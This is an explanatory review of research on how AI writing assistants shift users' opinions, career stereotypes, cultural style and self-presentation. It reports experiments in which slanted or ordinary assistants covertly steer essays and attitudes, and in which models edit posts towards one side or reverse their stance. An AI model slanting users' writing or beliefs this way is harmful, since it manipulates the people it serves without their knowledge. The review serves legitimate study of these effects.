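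*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test at a university in Dhaka, which included the balanced group missing from the 2023 study. 123 students each read a short biography of a fictional student and wrote a career plan of at least 200 words for that person. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some consulted a chat assistant instructed to ignore gender stereotypes, and some consulted one instructed to follow them. Both assistants used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. A classifier counted "agentic" sentences, which describe a person as independent or ambitious rather than warm and cooperative. The researchers also checked whether the recommended job was one in which the fictional student's gender makes up more than 60% of American workers.

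| Condition | Agentic sentences, male biography | Agentic sentences, female biography | Job matches gender stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 68% | 64% | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 72% | 48% | 71% |

The biased assistant made essays about women less agentic and left essays about men roughly as they were. The neutral assistant had no such effect, so the bias must be responsible, not the presence of an assistant. Hossain and colleagues also suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce stereotyping below what students produce alone. Their data don't really support this. With about 40 students in each condition, the differences between the neutral and unassisted groups are well within the range of chance.

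None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions. Each student wrote about only one person, which made the bias harder to notice, since steering a woman towards nursing looks like a stereotype mainly when one can see that the same biography with a man's name leads to engineering. Unlike participants in the experiments with inline suggestions, the students could not simply ignore the assistant, because they had to send it at least three requests. The researchers measured only the essays, so it is unknown whether the students' beliefs about women and careers changed.

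According to Hossain and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Thiemo Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) found no gender bias in peer reviews that students had written in German with an AI assistant. But the assistant's suggestions had shown no significant bias either, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of a biased assistant.

*Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) measured judgements as well as text. In its preregistered experiment, 672 people evaluated two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John, with the help of short inline suggestions. The suggestions for John were always neutral. Those for Jennifer contained stereotypically male traits such as "analytical" and "ambitious", stereotypically female ones such as "supportive", or neutral ones. Participants who saw the male traits rated Jennifer as more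 competent, chose her as the leader and offered her a higher salary, but were less willing to work with her. Slanted suggestions can therefore change judgements they never mention, including in ways their designer did not want.

This experiment, by a team that shares no members with those behind the 2023 and 2026 papers, supports the claim that slanted suggestions can influence what people think. It is an easier case than the death penalty, though, because participants had only just read about Jennifer and had no earlier opinion of her. The most useful next step would be for an unconnected team to repeat the experiments on political attitudes. This should not be difficult, since Jakesch and colleagues have published their materials, code and data.

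### How long the shift lasts

The main experiments with writing assistants ended within minutes of the writing task, with no later follow-up. Jakesch and colleagues left it to future studies to test whether opinion shifts last, and thought the shift in their own participants was probably temporary. Dolan likewise lists the short time frame among the limits of the 2026 research. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments on AI persuasion, notes that nearly all of them measured opinions immediately and that follow-ups are rare.

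Surveying the 2023 participants again would no longer show how long the original shift in their opinions lasted. Jakesch and colleagues later invited them back to explain the experiment and its results, and gave them a link to a nonpartisan overview of the arguments about social media. This was the decent thing to do, but any later survey would also measure the effect of the explanation. Researchers who want to know how long an effect lasts have to plan a follow-up survey and run it before they explain the experiment.

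For now, the best available evidence on how long these effects last comes from chatbots that openly argue with people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on political attitudes remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after a conversation, in most cases close to ten. The AI's effect was still detectable, but only 14% of it remained. In a related experiment on charitable giving, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

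If a shift of d = 0.2 from a writing assistant faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.08 after a month and 0.03 after ten. Effects that small are expensive to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a shift of d = 0.2 takes about 390 people per group, fewer than Jakesch and colleagues had. Detecting d = 0.08 takes about 2,450 per group, and d = 0.03 more than 17,000. A follow-up of the usual size could therefore find nothing even if some of the shift had lasted.

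Opinion shifts caused by writing with an assistant may not fade at the same rate as those caused by talking to a chatbot. People who have argued for a position in their own words might remember it better than something a chatbot told them, or they might soon forget a six-minute paid task. The chatbot studies also followed people after one or two conversations, whereas someone whose email program has a slant encounters it repeatedly. An experiment lasting several weeks could show whether repeated exposure keeps renewing the shift or whether people get used to the suggestions and stop reading them.

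## Why writing with suggestions changes opinions

How long an opinion shift lasts, and what might prevent it, depends partly on what causes it. Bhat and colleagues have looked most closely at the writing process. They asked 19 people to write about social media with an assistant that either favoured or opposed it, then interviewed each of them straight afterwards for 30 to 45 minutes. In the interview, a replay tool showed the text and suggestions appearing as they had during the session. The interviewer paused the replay at revealing moments, such as when the writer accepted a suggestion, and asked what they had been thinking. People are often poor at explaining their own behaviour, even while watching a replay, so it helps that the researchers also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

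Researchers found that people writing with an assistant responded to what it offered instead of starting from their own ideas, a pattern they call reactive writing. It has three stages: the suggestion draws the writer's attention, the writer keeps it if they agree with it, and then they adapt it.

### What happens when a suggestion appears

In older models of writing, a writer begins by searching their memory for something to say, and the interviewees did begin that way. One remembered making friends during the pandemic, and another thought of a spouse who had lost friends in political arguments online. But the suggestions appeared when they paused for a second or two, which is when they were working out their next sentence. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one participant, a trained writer who started typing faster to keep the suggestions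 away.

Judging by the logs, people also seem to have spent a lot of time reading suggestions. Those with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated that the control group's pauses would have kept suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds, so the assistant seems to have added nearly 40 seconds of pausing.

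Most interviewees kept a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, and some kept it if it merely didn't contradict what they had planned to say. One had intended to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Interviewees were also more willing to keep well-written suggestions. Two read the first few suggestions carefully, came to trust the assistant, and then accepted sentences without reading them to the end. Three others found the assistant irritating throughout.

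Writers then made the accepted text their own by shortening it, changing words or adding examples from their lives. One deleted "overall" from a suggested sentence saying that social media was good for society overall, which softened the claim, but the essay still followed the assistant's line of argument. The same person accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then explained from experience why it was true. Rejected suggestions could also influence what people wrote about. Two participants wrote counterarguments to suggestions they disliked.

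To look for this in the logs, the researchers sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as global connectivity, addiction and bullying. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the essays written with it. The writers typed about half of that text themselves. The table shows how closely the topics of the suggestions and the essays matched.

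| Link between suggestions and essays | Whole essay | Text the writers typed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in topic frequency that suggestions account for | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion about it, compared with none | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. The assistant continues the writer's text, so somebody who has just brought up addiction is likely to get a suggestion about addiction. Some topics are also common in essays about social media, whether or not the writer has help. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

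The comparison with the control group is more convincing because the original researchers assigned people to groups at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connectivity. That comparison covers the whole essay, including any suggestions the writers accepted. The evidence that suggestions also change what people type themselves is weaker because it comes from the correlations and the interviews.

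### Why writers felt in control

Nearly all the interviewees felt in charge of their essays. One said the AI had not influenced them because they had chosen not to use some of its suggestions. Interviewees could reject, edit or delete anything, but they had no say in which suggestions appeared.

Suppose a writer would agree with ten arguments about social media, five on each side, and the assistant suggests four of the critical ones and one of the favourable ones. The writer can check each suggestion, accept all five and end up with an essay that is four to one against social media, even though they believe every sentence in it. Checking suggestions one at a time cannot reveal the slant, because it comes from which arguments the assistant suggested and which it left out.

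Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, the theory that news organisations have more influence over which issues people think about than over their opinions on those issues. That would explain why the essays covered different topics, but it doesn't fully explain why people answered differently when a survey later asked whether social media is good for society.

### Three classic explanations

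Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 experiments on political attitudes, told Dolan that her team had not designed them to identify the cause. She named biased scanning, cognitive dissonance and self-perception as possible causes. All three are from an old debate among psychologists about why people come to believe what they have been made to say.

Irving Janis and Bert King had people improvise a speech in favour of a view they disagreed with. The speakers moved further towards that view than people who only heard the speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments. This is called biased scanning. Searching your mind for one side's arguments makes them come to mind more easily later, when somebody asks for your opinion.

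Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, proposed a different cause. They had Stanford students spend an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs, then paid some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been fun. An interviewer later asked the students how enjoyable the tasks were, on a scale from −5 to 5. Those who hadn't told anyone it was fun gave an average rating of −0.45, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 and 1.35 for those paid $1.

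Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains why the smaller payment had the larger effect. Believing one thing and saying another is uncomfortable, and changing the belief is one way to relieve the discomfort. If *D* stands for everything that conflicts with what the person said, and *C* for everything that justifies it, the amount of dissonance depends on

D / (D + C)

Twenty dollars adds a lot to *C*, so the student has a good reason for the lie and less need to change their mind. Festinger and Carlsmith also recorded the conversations to check whether the $1 students had argued harder, as biased scanning would require. They had not, and if anything the $20 students were slightly more persuasive. But each group had only 20 students after the researchers excluded 11, seven of them from the $1 group.

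Daryl Bem's self-perception theory can explain the same result without assuming that the students felt any discomfort. According to the theory, as *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) summarises it, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour and its circumstances. A student paid $20 can explain having praised the pegs by the money, but a student paid $1 can't, and so concludes that the pegs can't have been that dull.

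A much larger experiment has since weakened both of these accounts. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some students had to write an essay arguing for a policy they opposed, such as higher tuition fees. Others wrote the same kind of essay after the experimenter stressed that it was voluntary, and a third group wrote about something neutral. Arguing for the policy moved attitudes towards it, compared with writing the neutral essay, but stressing that the essay was voluntary made no significant difference.

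According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Willem Sleegers thinks the essay's effect tends to support the core of dissonance theory. The effect fits biased scanning at least as well, because people who argue for higher fees have to think of reasons for them whether or not they volunteered. If dissonance were the cause, choice should have mattered, because being ordered to write the essay is a justification for writing it. Choice should also have mattered if the cause were self-perception, because an essay written under orders reveals little about its writer. But students without a choice still rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 out of 9, compared with 6.5 for those with one, so some may have felt they were writing voluntarily.

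### Checking the explanations against the data

Jakesch and colleagues discuss two more possible explanations. Suggestions may contain arguments that are new to the writer, or the writer may defer to an assistant that seems to be an expert. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation in three cases that could help tell them apart. The last row gives the results so far.

| Explanation | Writers who accept no suggestions | People who read a list of the arguments, then write alone | People with firm prior views |
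|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Shift, because they have read the arguments | Shift about as much as assisted writers | Small shift, as they know most of the arguments |
| Biased scanning | Shift, if the suggestions direct their thinking | Smaller shift than assisted writers | Small shift, as their own arguments come to mind easily |
| Self-perception | Shift only if their own sentences lean that way | Shift only if their essay leans that way | Little or no shift, as they already know what they think |
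| Cognitive dissonance | Shift only if they wrote against their own view | Shift only if they wrote against their own view | Large shift if they write against their view, which they will rarely do |
| Deference | Shift, if they trust the assistant | Similar shift, if they trust the source equally | Small shift, as they trust their own judgement |
| **Observed** | Apparently shifted | Smaller shift than assisted writers | Not tested directly |

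The static list's weaker effect suggests that new information doesn't fully explain the shift in opinions. Jakesch and colleagues add that their assisted posts differed from the control group's from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns the posts rather than the writers' beliefs, and a suggestion can appear before the first sentence is finished. A better reason to doubt the role of new information is that most of the arguments were familiar. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. They had presumably heard of both, so the suggestion reminded them of an argument they already knew.

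It is unclear whether people who accepted no suggestions changed their opinions. Dolan reports that they did, but Williams-Ceci said that attitudes shifted "even including" them, which could mean only that the average effect held with those people in the analysis. Even if they did shift, self-perception or dissonance could still explain it, since they may have made the assistant's points in their own words. One could check this with the public data from 2023 by comparing their essays with the control group's to see whether theirs leaned more towards the assistant's side.

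Dissonance seems the least likely of the five explanations for most writers. It requires people to write something they don't believe, and Bhat and colleagues' interviewees mostly kept suggestions they agreed with. One interviewee noticed in the replay that they had moved away from their original neutral position, but said they were fine with it, so they don't seem to have felt discomfort.

Deference is harder to judge. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 84% of participants whose assistant agreed with them called it knowledgeable, and only 15% of those whose assistant disagreed said it was not. But the survey asked this after the task, when participants the assistant had persuaded would naturally think well of it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites earlier work in which people perceived a persuasive model no differently from a neutral one. Warnings about the slant also made no difference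 in the 2026 experiment. This is some evidence against deference, although people can think an expert is biased and still consider them knowledgeable.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns firm views, because Jakesch and colleagues avoided topics that provoke them. The 2026 experiment included the death penalty, on which more people have presumably made up their minds, but choosing such a topic is a poor substitute for asking each person how certain they are. Dissonance theory makes a different prediction about firm views from the other explanations. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* explains that important beliefs count for more in Festinger's calculation of dissonance, so a committed opponent of the death penalty who ended up arguing for it should feel the most pressure to change.

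Biased scanning fits the available results best, though nobody designed these experiments to test it. But Janis and King's speakers had to think up the arguments themselves, whereas an assistant supplies them. Someone who accepts suggestions without reading them should therefore produce a very slanted essay and hardly change their mind, while someone who takes one idea and develops it might change more. This could partly explain why the 2023 experiment found a smaller shift in the writers' attitudes than in their posts.

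### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could start by asking people for their opinions, and how certain they are, at least a week before the writing task, as most of Vaidis and colleagues' laboratories did for opinions. They could then assign people at random to four groups:

- The control group writes about the death penalty without an assistant.
- The standard group writes about it with a slanted assistant and can accept suggestions as usual.
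- The read-only group sees slanted suggestions while writing but has no way to accept them.
- The spectator group watches suggestions from somebody else's session at the same pace, then writes about an unrelated subject.

The read-only group would solve the problem that participants choose for themselves whether to accept any suggestions. If new information causes the shift, people who only read should shift about as much as people who write. If self-perception or dissonance causes it, they should not shift at all, because they have written nothing about the death penalty. If biased scanning causes it, their shift should fall somewhere in between.

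Before the final survey, a random half of each group would spend three minutes listing arguments for the side that the assistant opposed. This should shrink a shift caused by biased scanning, because both sides' arguments would then be fresh in people's minds. It should have much less effect on a shift caused by self-perception, because the essay hasn't changed and a list written on instruction is weak evidence of what its writer believes. People's initial certainty would help separate self-perception from dissonance, since firm views should reduce the effect of self-perception but increase dissonance among people who wrote against those views. To test deference, the researchers could tell half the participants that the software is an old program that often makes mistakes.

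*Borrowed or kept?* compares people who generate their own ideas before using AI with people who adopt AI text directly, and then has everyone write an essay without help. It measures the quality of their reasoning, but the same procedure would work for attitudes. A study of opinion change could add a group that writes down its own arguments before seeing any suggestions. If suggestions change minds by interrupting the search for ideas, that group should shift less.

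Such an experiment would be expensive. Two groups that both see slanted suggestions might differ by only d = 0.1. Detecting that difference would take about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 6,300 for all four, by the formula used earlier for follow-up surveys.

### Repeated exposure

The best evidence on repeated exposure to a biased AI comes from a task about judging faces, which didn't involve writing or politics. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad. After answering, participants saw the answer of an AI that called about 65% of the sets sad, and could then change their own.

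Before working with the AI, people called 49.9% of the sets of faces sad. Once the AI was introduced, they gave a first answer on each set before seeing the AI's, and the share of sets they first called sad rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. People had learned the AI's bias and were applying it to faces it had not yet judged. The drift was smaller when the researchers told participants that the AI's answers came from another person, which suggests that deference to the machine played some part. But the face task has correct answers, and it's reasonable to learn from a source that seems good at it, whereas an assistant that keeps arguing against the death penalty gives its user no comparable reason to think it is right.

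Trust may also grow with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more competent and more useful over several sessions, whichever version they had. Similarly, two of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees stopped reading suggestions to the end partway through a single short essay. Effects could also overlap if they last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgement were still present 14 to 16 days later in the 47 people who returned. That group was small and was chatting rather than writing, but someone who uses a writing assistant every day would see many more suggestions in two weeks.

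Dolan notes that it remains unclear whether repeated exposure to a writing assistant would compound the shift. The explanations also lead to different expectations here. If new information is the cause, the shift should level off once a writer has seen the assistant's main arguments. If biased scanning is the cause, each new writing task could bring the same arguments back to mind, and the shift might fade during a week's break. If self-perception is the cause, the shift could keep growing as people write more emails and essays from which to infer what they think. A two-month experiment that switched the assistant off halfway through could tell these patterns apart.

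## What ordinary assistants do to a text and its writer

The main experiments on political attitudes used assistants that researchers had instructed to take a side. Most people write with ordinary assistants, which have no such instruction. Four studies have measured how these assistants affect texts and readers' impressions of the writers. None tested whether the writers changed their own minds, so the results apply only to the opinions they expressed.

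### Inline suggestions with no hidden instruction

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: descriptions of a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants in each country wrote alone. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, shown in the same kind of grey text as in the experiments with biased assistants. The model's instructions named the topic but no country.

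The assistant always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. When Indian participants began writing about a public figure, its first suggestion was never the person they had in mind and, with one exception, was a Western celebrity. Suggestions can therefore be biased without any hidden instruction.

Participants mostly kept to their own choices. Of the 24 Indians who wrote alone, none chose sushi and three chose Christmas. Of the 36 with the assistant, three chose sushi and five chose Christmas, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. The descriptions changed more. One participant writing alone about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family. Another, who had the assistant, left out the worship and called Diwali a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

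To measure such changes, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic (maximum 1) was 0.48 when both groups wrote alone and 0.54 when both had the assistant. Using the same assistant could make two groups more alike without either adopting the other's style, so the researchers also compared assisted texts from one country with unassisted texts from the other. The assistant brought Indian texts closer to unassisted American ones (d = 0.22) than it brought American texts to unassisted Indian ones (d = 0.12).

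Both effects are small, and they are less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because the tests counted every pair of texts as a separate observation even though each text belonged to more than twenty pairs. A different test gave a similar result. Agarwal and colleagues trained a program to tell Indian texts from American ones, and it was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without the assistant and 83.5% for texts written with it. For the email to the boss, which contains no food or festivals that could reveal where the author is from, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

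### How assisted writers come across

A much larger project, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), measured how readers perceive assisted writers. In its main study, 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom each gave their views on three political propositions, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. The researchers drew these at random from a list of 100 that included equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing positions. For each one, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

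An assistant then received the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph, and wrote its own paragraph. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o, three leading models of mid-2025. Participants edited the assistant's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, and said which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, without any hint that AI had written some of them. Since each pair of paragraphs came from the same person, a consistent difference in ratings shows how the assistant changed the way that person came across, which Röttger and colleagues call distortion. They left out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, because few people would send a version they liked less. Including those cases did not change the overall results.

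| How the writer or paragraph seemed to readers | Average change with the assistant, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their views | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

The increase in confidence is about a third of a standard deviation. Readers also thought assisted writers were better educated. The odds that they placed a writer above any given level of education were 5.3 times as high for assisted writers. If half the readers placed someone above that level after reading the person's own paragraph, about 84% would do so after reading the assisted one. Readers guessed higher incomes for assisted writers, too, and were more likely to think they were native English speakers.

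The assistants had the largest effect on how writers came across when the writers' own paragraphs had made a weak impression. Writers who had seemed among the least confident were rated about 18 points more confident with assistance, while those who had seemed among the most confident gained fewer than three points. This made writers harder to tell apart. On 22 of the 29 attributes, ratings varied less for the assisted paragraphs than for the writers' own paragraphs.

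Distortion also depended on how much input the assistant received. Across the 20 attributes that readers rated in points, the average change was 10.5 points when the assistant received only a rating and 10.2 when it received bullet points. When it received a full paragraph, the average change was 6.0 points if it was told to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it. The three assistants' averages were all between 8.6 and 8.8 points, so the distortion does not seem specific to one company's product.

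### Why writers accept the result

Participants changed the assistant's paragraph in only 23% of cases, and most of those edits were minor, as research on defaults would predict. But convenience can't fully explain why participants liked the result, because they had already written a paragraph of their own and still preferred the assistant's in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

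Someone with firm opinions may write a hesitant paragraph because writing is hard, so an assistant that makes them sound confident could be correcting a false impression. Röttger and colleagues checked this by comparing readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves. Overall, the assistants made the impressions less accurate, which suggests that most of the change can fairly be called "distortion".

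Writers also disliked some of these changes when the researchers described them. On a scale where 50 means ambivalent, their average tolerance was 81 for an assistant that made their writing clearer and 35 for one that made their political views seem more extreme. They may not have noticed the second effect in their own paragraphs. Writers can see that a sentence has become clearer, but to judge how extreme they sound, they have to imagine reading it as a stranger. Failing to notice can't be the only reason they didn't edit more, though, because a general warning about such distortions did not lead another group of writers to do so. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit more when their reputation or job is at stake.

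### Trust and persuasion

Röttger and colleagues then tested whether assisted paragraphs also affect what readers do and believe. In one experiment, 802 readers played four rounds of a trust game. In each round they received 20p and decided how much to give to the writer of a paragraph. They understood that the writer would receive three times that amount and could return some of it, so giving more was a sign of trust. On average, readers gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was assisted.

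In another experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition on a 100-point scale before and after reading a paragraph about it. Paragraphs written with an AI assistant moved readers 1.41 points further towards the side the paragraph took than paragraphs people had written alone.

Both experiments used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study. Half were the pairs in which the assistant had changed readers' impressions the most, and half were those in which it had changed them the least. The overall averages therefore combine two extremes and may not apply to a typical paragraph. The table shows each half separately.

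| Advantage of assisted over unassisted paragraphs | Pairs with the least distortion | Pairs with the most distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, in pence out of 20 | 0.58 | 2.49 |
| Persuasion, in points out of 100 | No clear difference | 2.87 |

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the gains in trust and persuasion come from distortion and not from AI assistance as such, but their comparison does not quite show that. Their measure of distortion counts every change in readers' ratings, including gains in clarity and informativeness. The assistants also changed weak paragraphs the most, so the pairs with the most distortion probably contain the worst human writing. Readers may have trusted and believed the better paragraph, as they would have if a skilled friend had written it, though they were still giving the author credit for the assistant's work.

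### Revising a finished essay

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant does less damage if the writer finishes a draft first and asks only for corrections. They used essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

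They used embeddings again to measure how far each revision had moved from its draft. The students' revisions moved a little, in many different directions, while the models' moved much further, mostly in the same direction, and ended up unlike anything the students had written. When told simply to revise the essay, the models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, because they replaced personal experience with more formal argument.

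Abdulhai and colleagues report that meaning shifted even when they asked for minimal or grammatical edits. Their prompts make this finding less alarming. For the "minimal" edits, they told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar length, which isn't really a request for minimal changes. When they asked only for grammar edits, the effect was much smaller. On one embedding scale, the grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by about 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the "minimal" edits.

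Some of the remaining shift probably came from the expert's comments. On a second embedding scale, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them, and the gap was similar for Gemini. The comments dealt with evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that followed them would have changed more than the grammar.

A small average shift can hide a serious mistake. One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped "perhaps" and reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Because an embedding summarises a whole essay, the swap would barely change it. Someone would have to compare the drafts and edits claim by claim to find out how often such reversals happen.

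### Which side the edits favour

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants' edits favour one side of an issue, which the distance between a draft and its revision doesn't show. They imitated the "improve my post" button that LinkedIn offered for more than two years and discontinued in 2026. They gave nine models short Twitter posts for and against six topics and asked them to improve the posts, polish them or make them more engaging. In every case, they also instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

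The researchers scored each post's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For every topic, they calculated the average embedding of the human posts in favour and the average embedding of those against. A post's score depended on which average it resembled more. They did this with five embedding models and combined the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The combined classifier put 86.6% of the human posts on the correct side. If *x* is a post's score before the edit and *y* its score afterwards, the bias of that edit is

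β = y − x

For example, one writer joked that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made them ugly, and added a feminist hashtag. The post scored 0.70. Llama 3.1 rewrote it as an earnest declaration of pride in fighting for equality, which scored 0.97, so β was about 0.26. Shifts in opposite directions cancel when averaged over many posts, so an average well above or below zero is a sign of directional bias. The researchers estimated this average separately for each model and topic, allowing for the original stance and for repeated edits of the same post.

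Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable. The other models mostly did the same, though a few of their biases were too small to distinguish from chance. Tsirtsis and colleagues left posts that had changed sides out of the main analysis, reasoning that few people would publish a post that contradicted what they meant to say, and counted them separately. The table gives the results for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model.

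| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

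Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, but its reversals on feminism and climate change were just as lopsided as Gemma's. Some reversals come from missed sarcasm. In one post, the writer pretended to be alarmed about ice cracking in summer and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Another model, Ministral 3, turned the post into a sincere warning with a hashtag demanding climate action.

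The opinions that models state only partly predict the bias in their edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model write a statement about each topic and scored it with the same classifier. The correlation between these stated opinions and the bias in the edits was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in bias. On atheism, the models wrote in its favour but edited against it. A company that checks its assistant only with a political questionnaire could therefore miss much of what it does to users' posts.

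Tone may explain some of the rest. Hostile posts about feminism often contain insults, and a model asked to improve one is likely to remove them. In a post of one or two sentences, the insult may have expressed most of the opposition. This would help explain why Gemma made posts more favourable to both Clinton and Trump. It would also fit the result for atheism, because some posts against atheism are warm expressions of Christian faith, and polishing makes them warmer. If tone is part of the explanation, the classifier may sometimes have classified politeness as agreement. Asking human readers to judge the posts, as Röttger and colleagues did, would help settle whether this happened.

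But tone can't fully explain the scores, because they also respond to political content. When the researchers added increasingly conservative viewpoints to Gemma's instructions, its bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed. In a second test, the models wrote posts based on single arguments from the web. Gemma turned 22% of the arguments for the death penalty into posts against it, but only 0.3% of the arguments against it into posts in favour. For Luna, the figures were 11% and 1.6%. Both models lean towards abolition even without the instruction to argue for it that researchers had to give an assistant in the death penalty experiment.

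### More extreme paragraphs, more neutral essays

Röttger and colleagues found that assistants made political paragraphs seem more extreme. Abdulhai and colleagues, in another part of their project, found that people who relied heavily on an assistant wrote more neutral essays. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write alone and 55 to have a chat assistant, GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. Of the people with the assistant, 28 were light users, who had it write less than 40% of their text, if any, and the other 27 were heavy users.

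Another model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the control essays were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone.

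Some of this difference may have existed before anyone used the assistant. Participants chose how much to use it, and those with no firm view about money may have been the most willing to let it write for them. They might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the assistant with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, although the light users would dilute any effect.

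Suppose the effect is real. It still doesn't contradict the other results, because the studies measured different things. Imagine two posts, one moderately against something (a score of 0.3) and one moderately in favour (0.7). The bias of an edit is β, as before, and the change in extremity is how much further the post ends up from the midpoint:

|y − 0.5| − |x − 0.5|

The table shows three things an assistant could do to the pair.

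| New scores | Average bias (β) | Average change in extremity | Most similar finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | +0.1 | Röttger and colleagues |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | Abdulhai and colleagues |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | +0.1 | 0 | Tsirtsis and colleagues |

An assistant could therefore look balanced on average while making everybody sound more extreme or less extreme. It could also favour one side without changing the average extremity, as in the last row.

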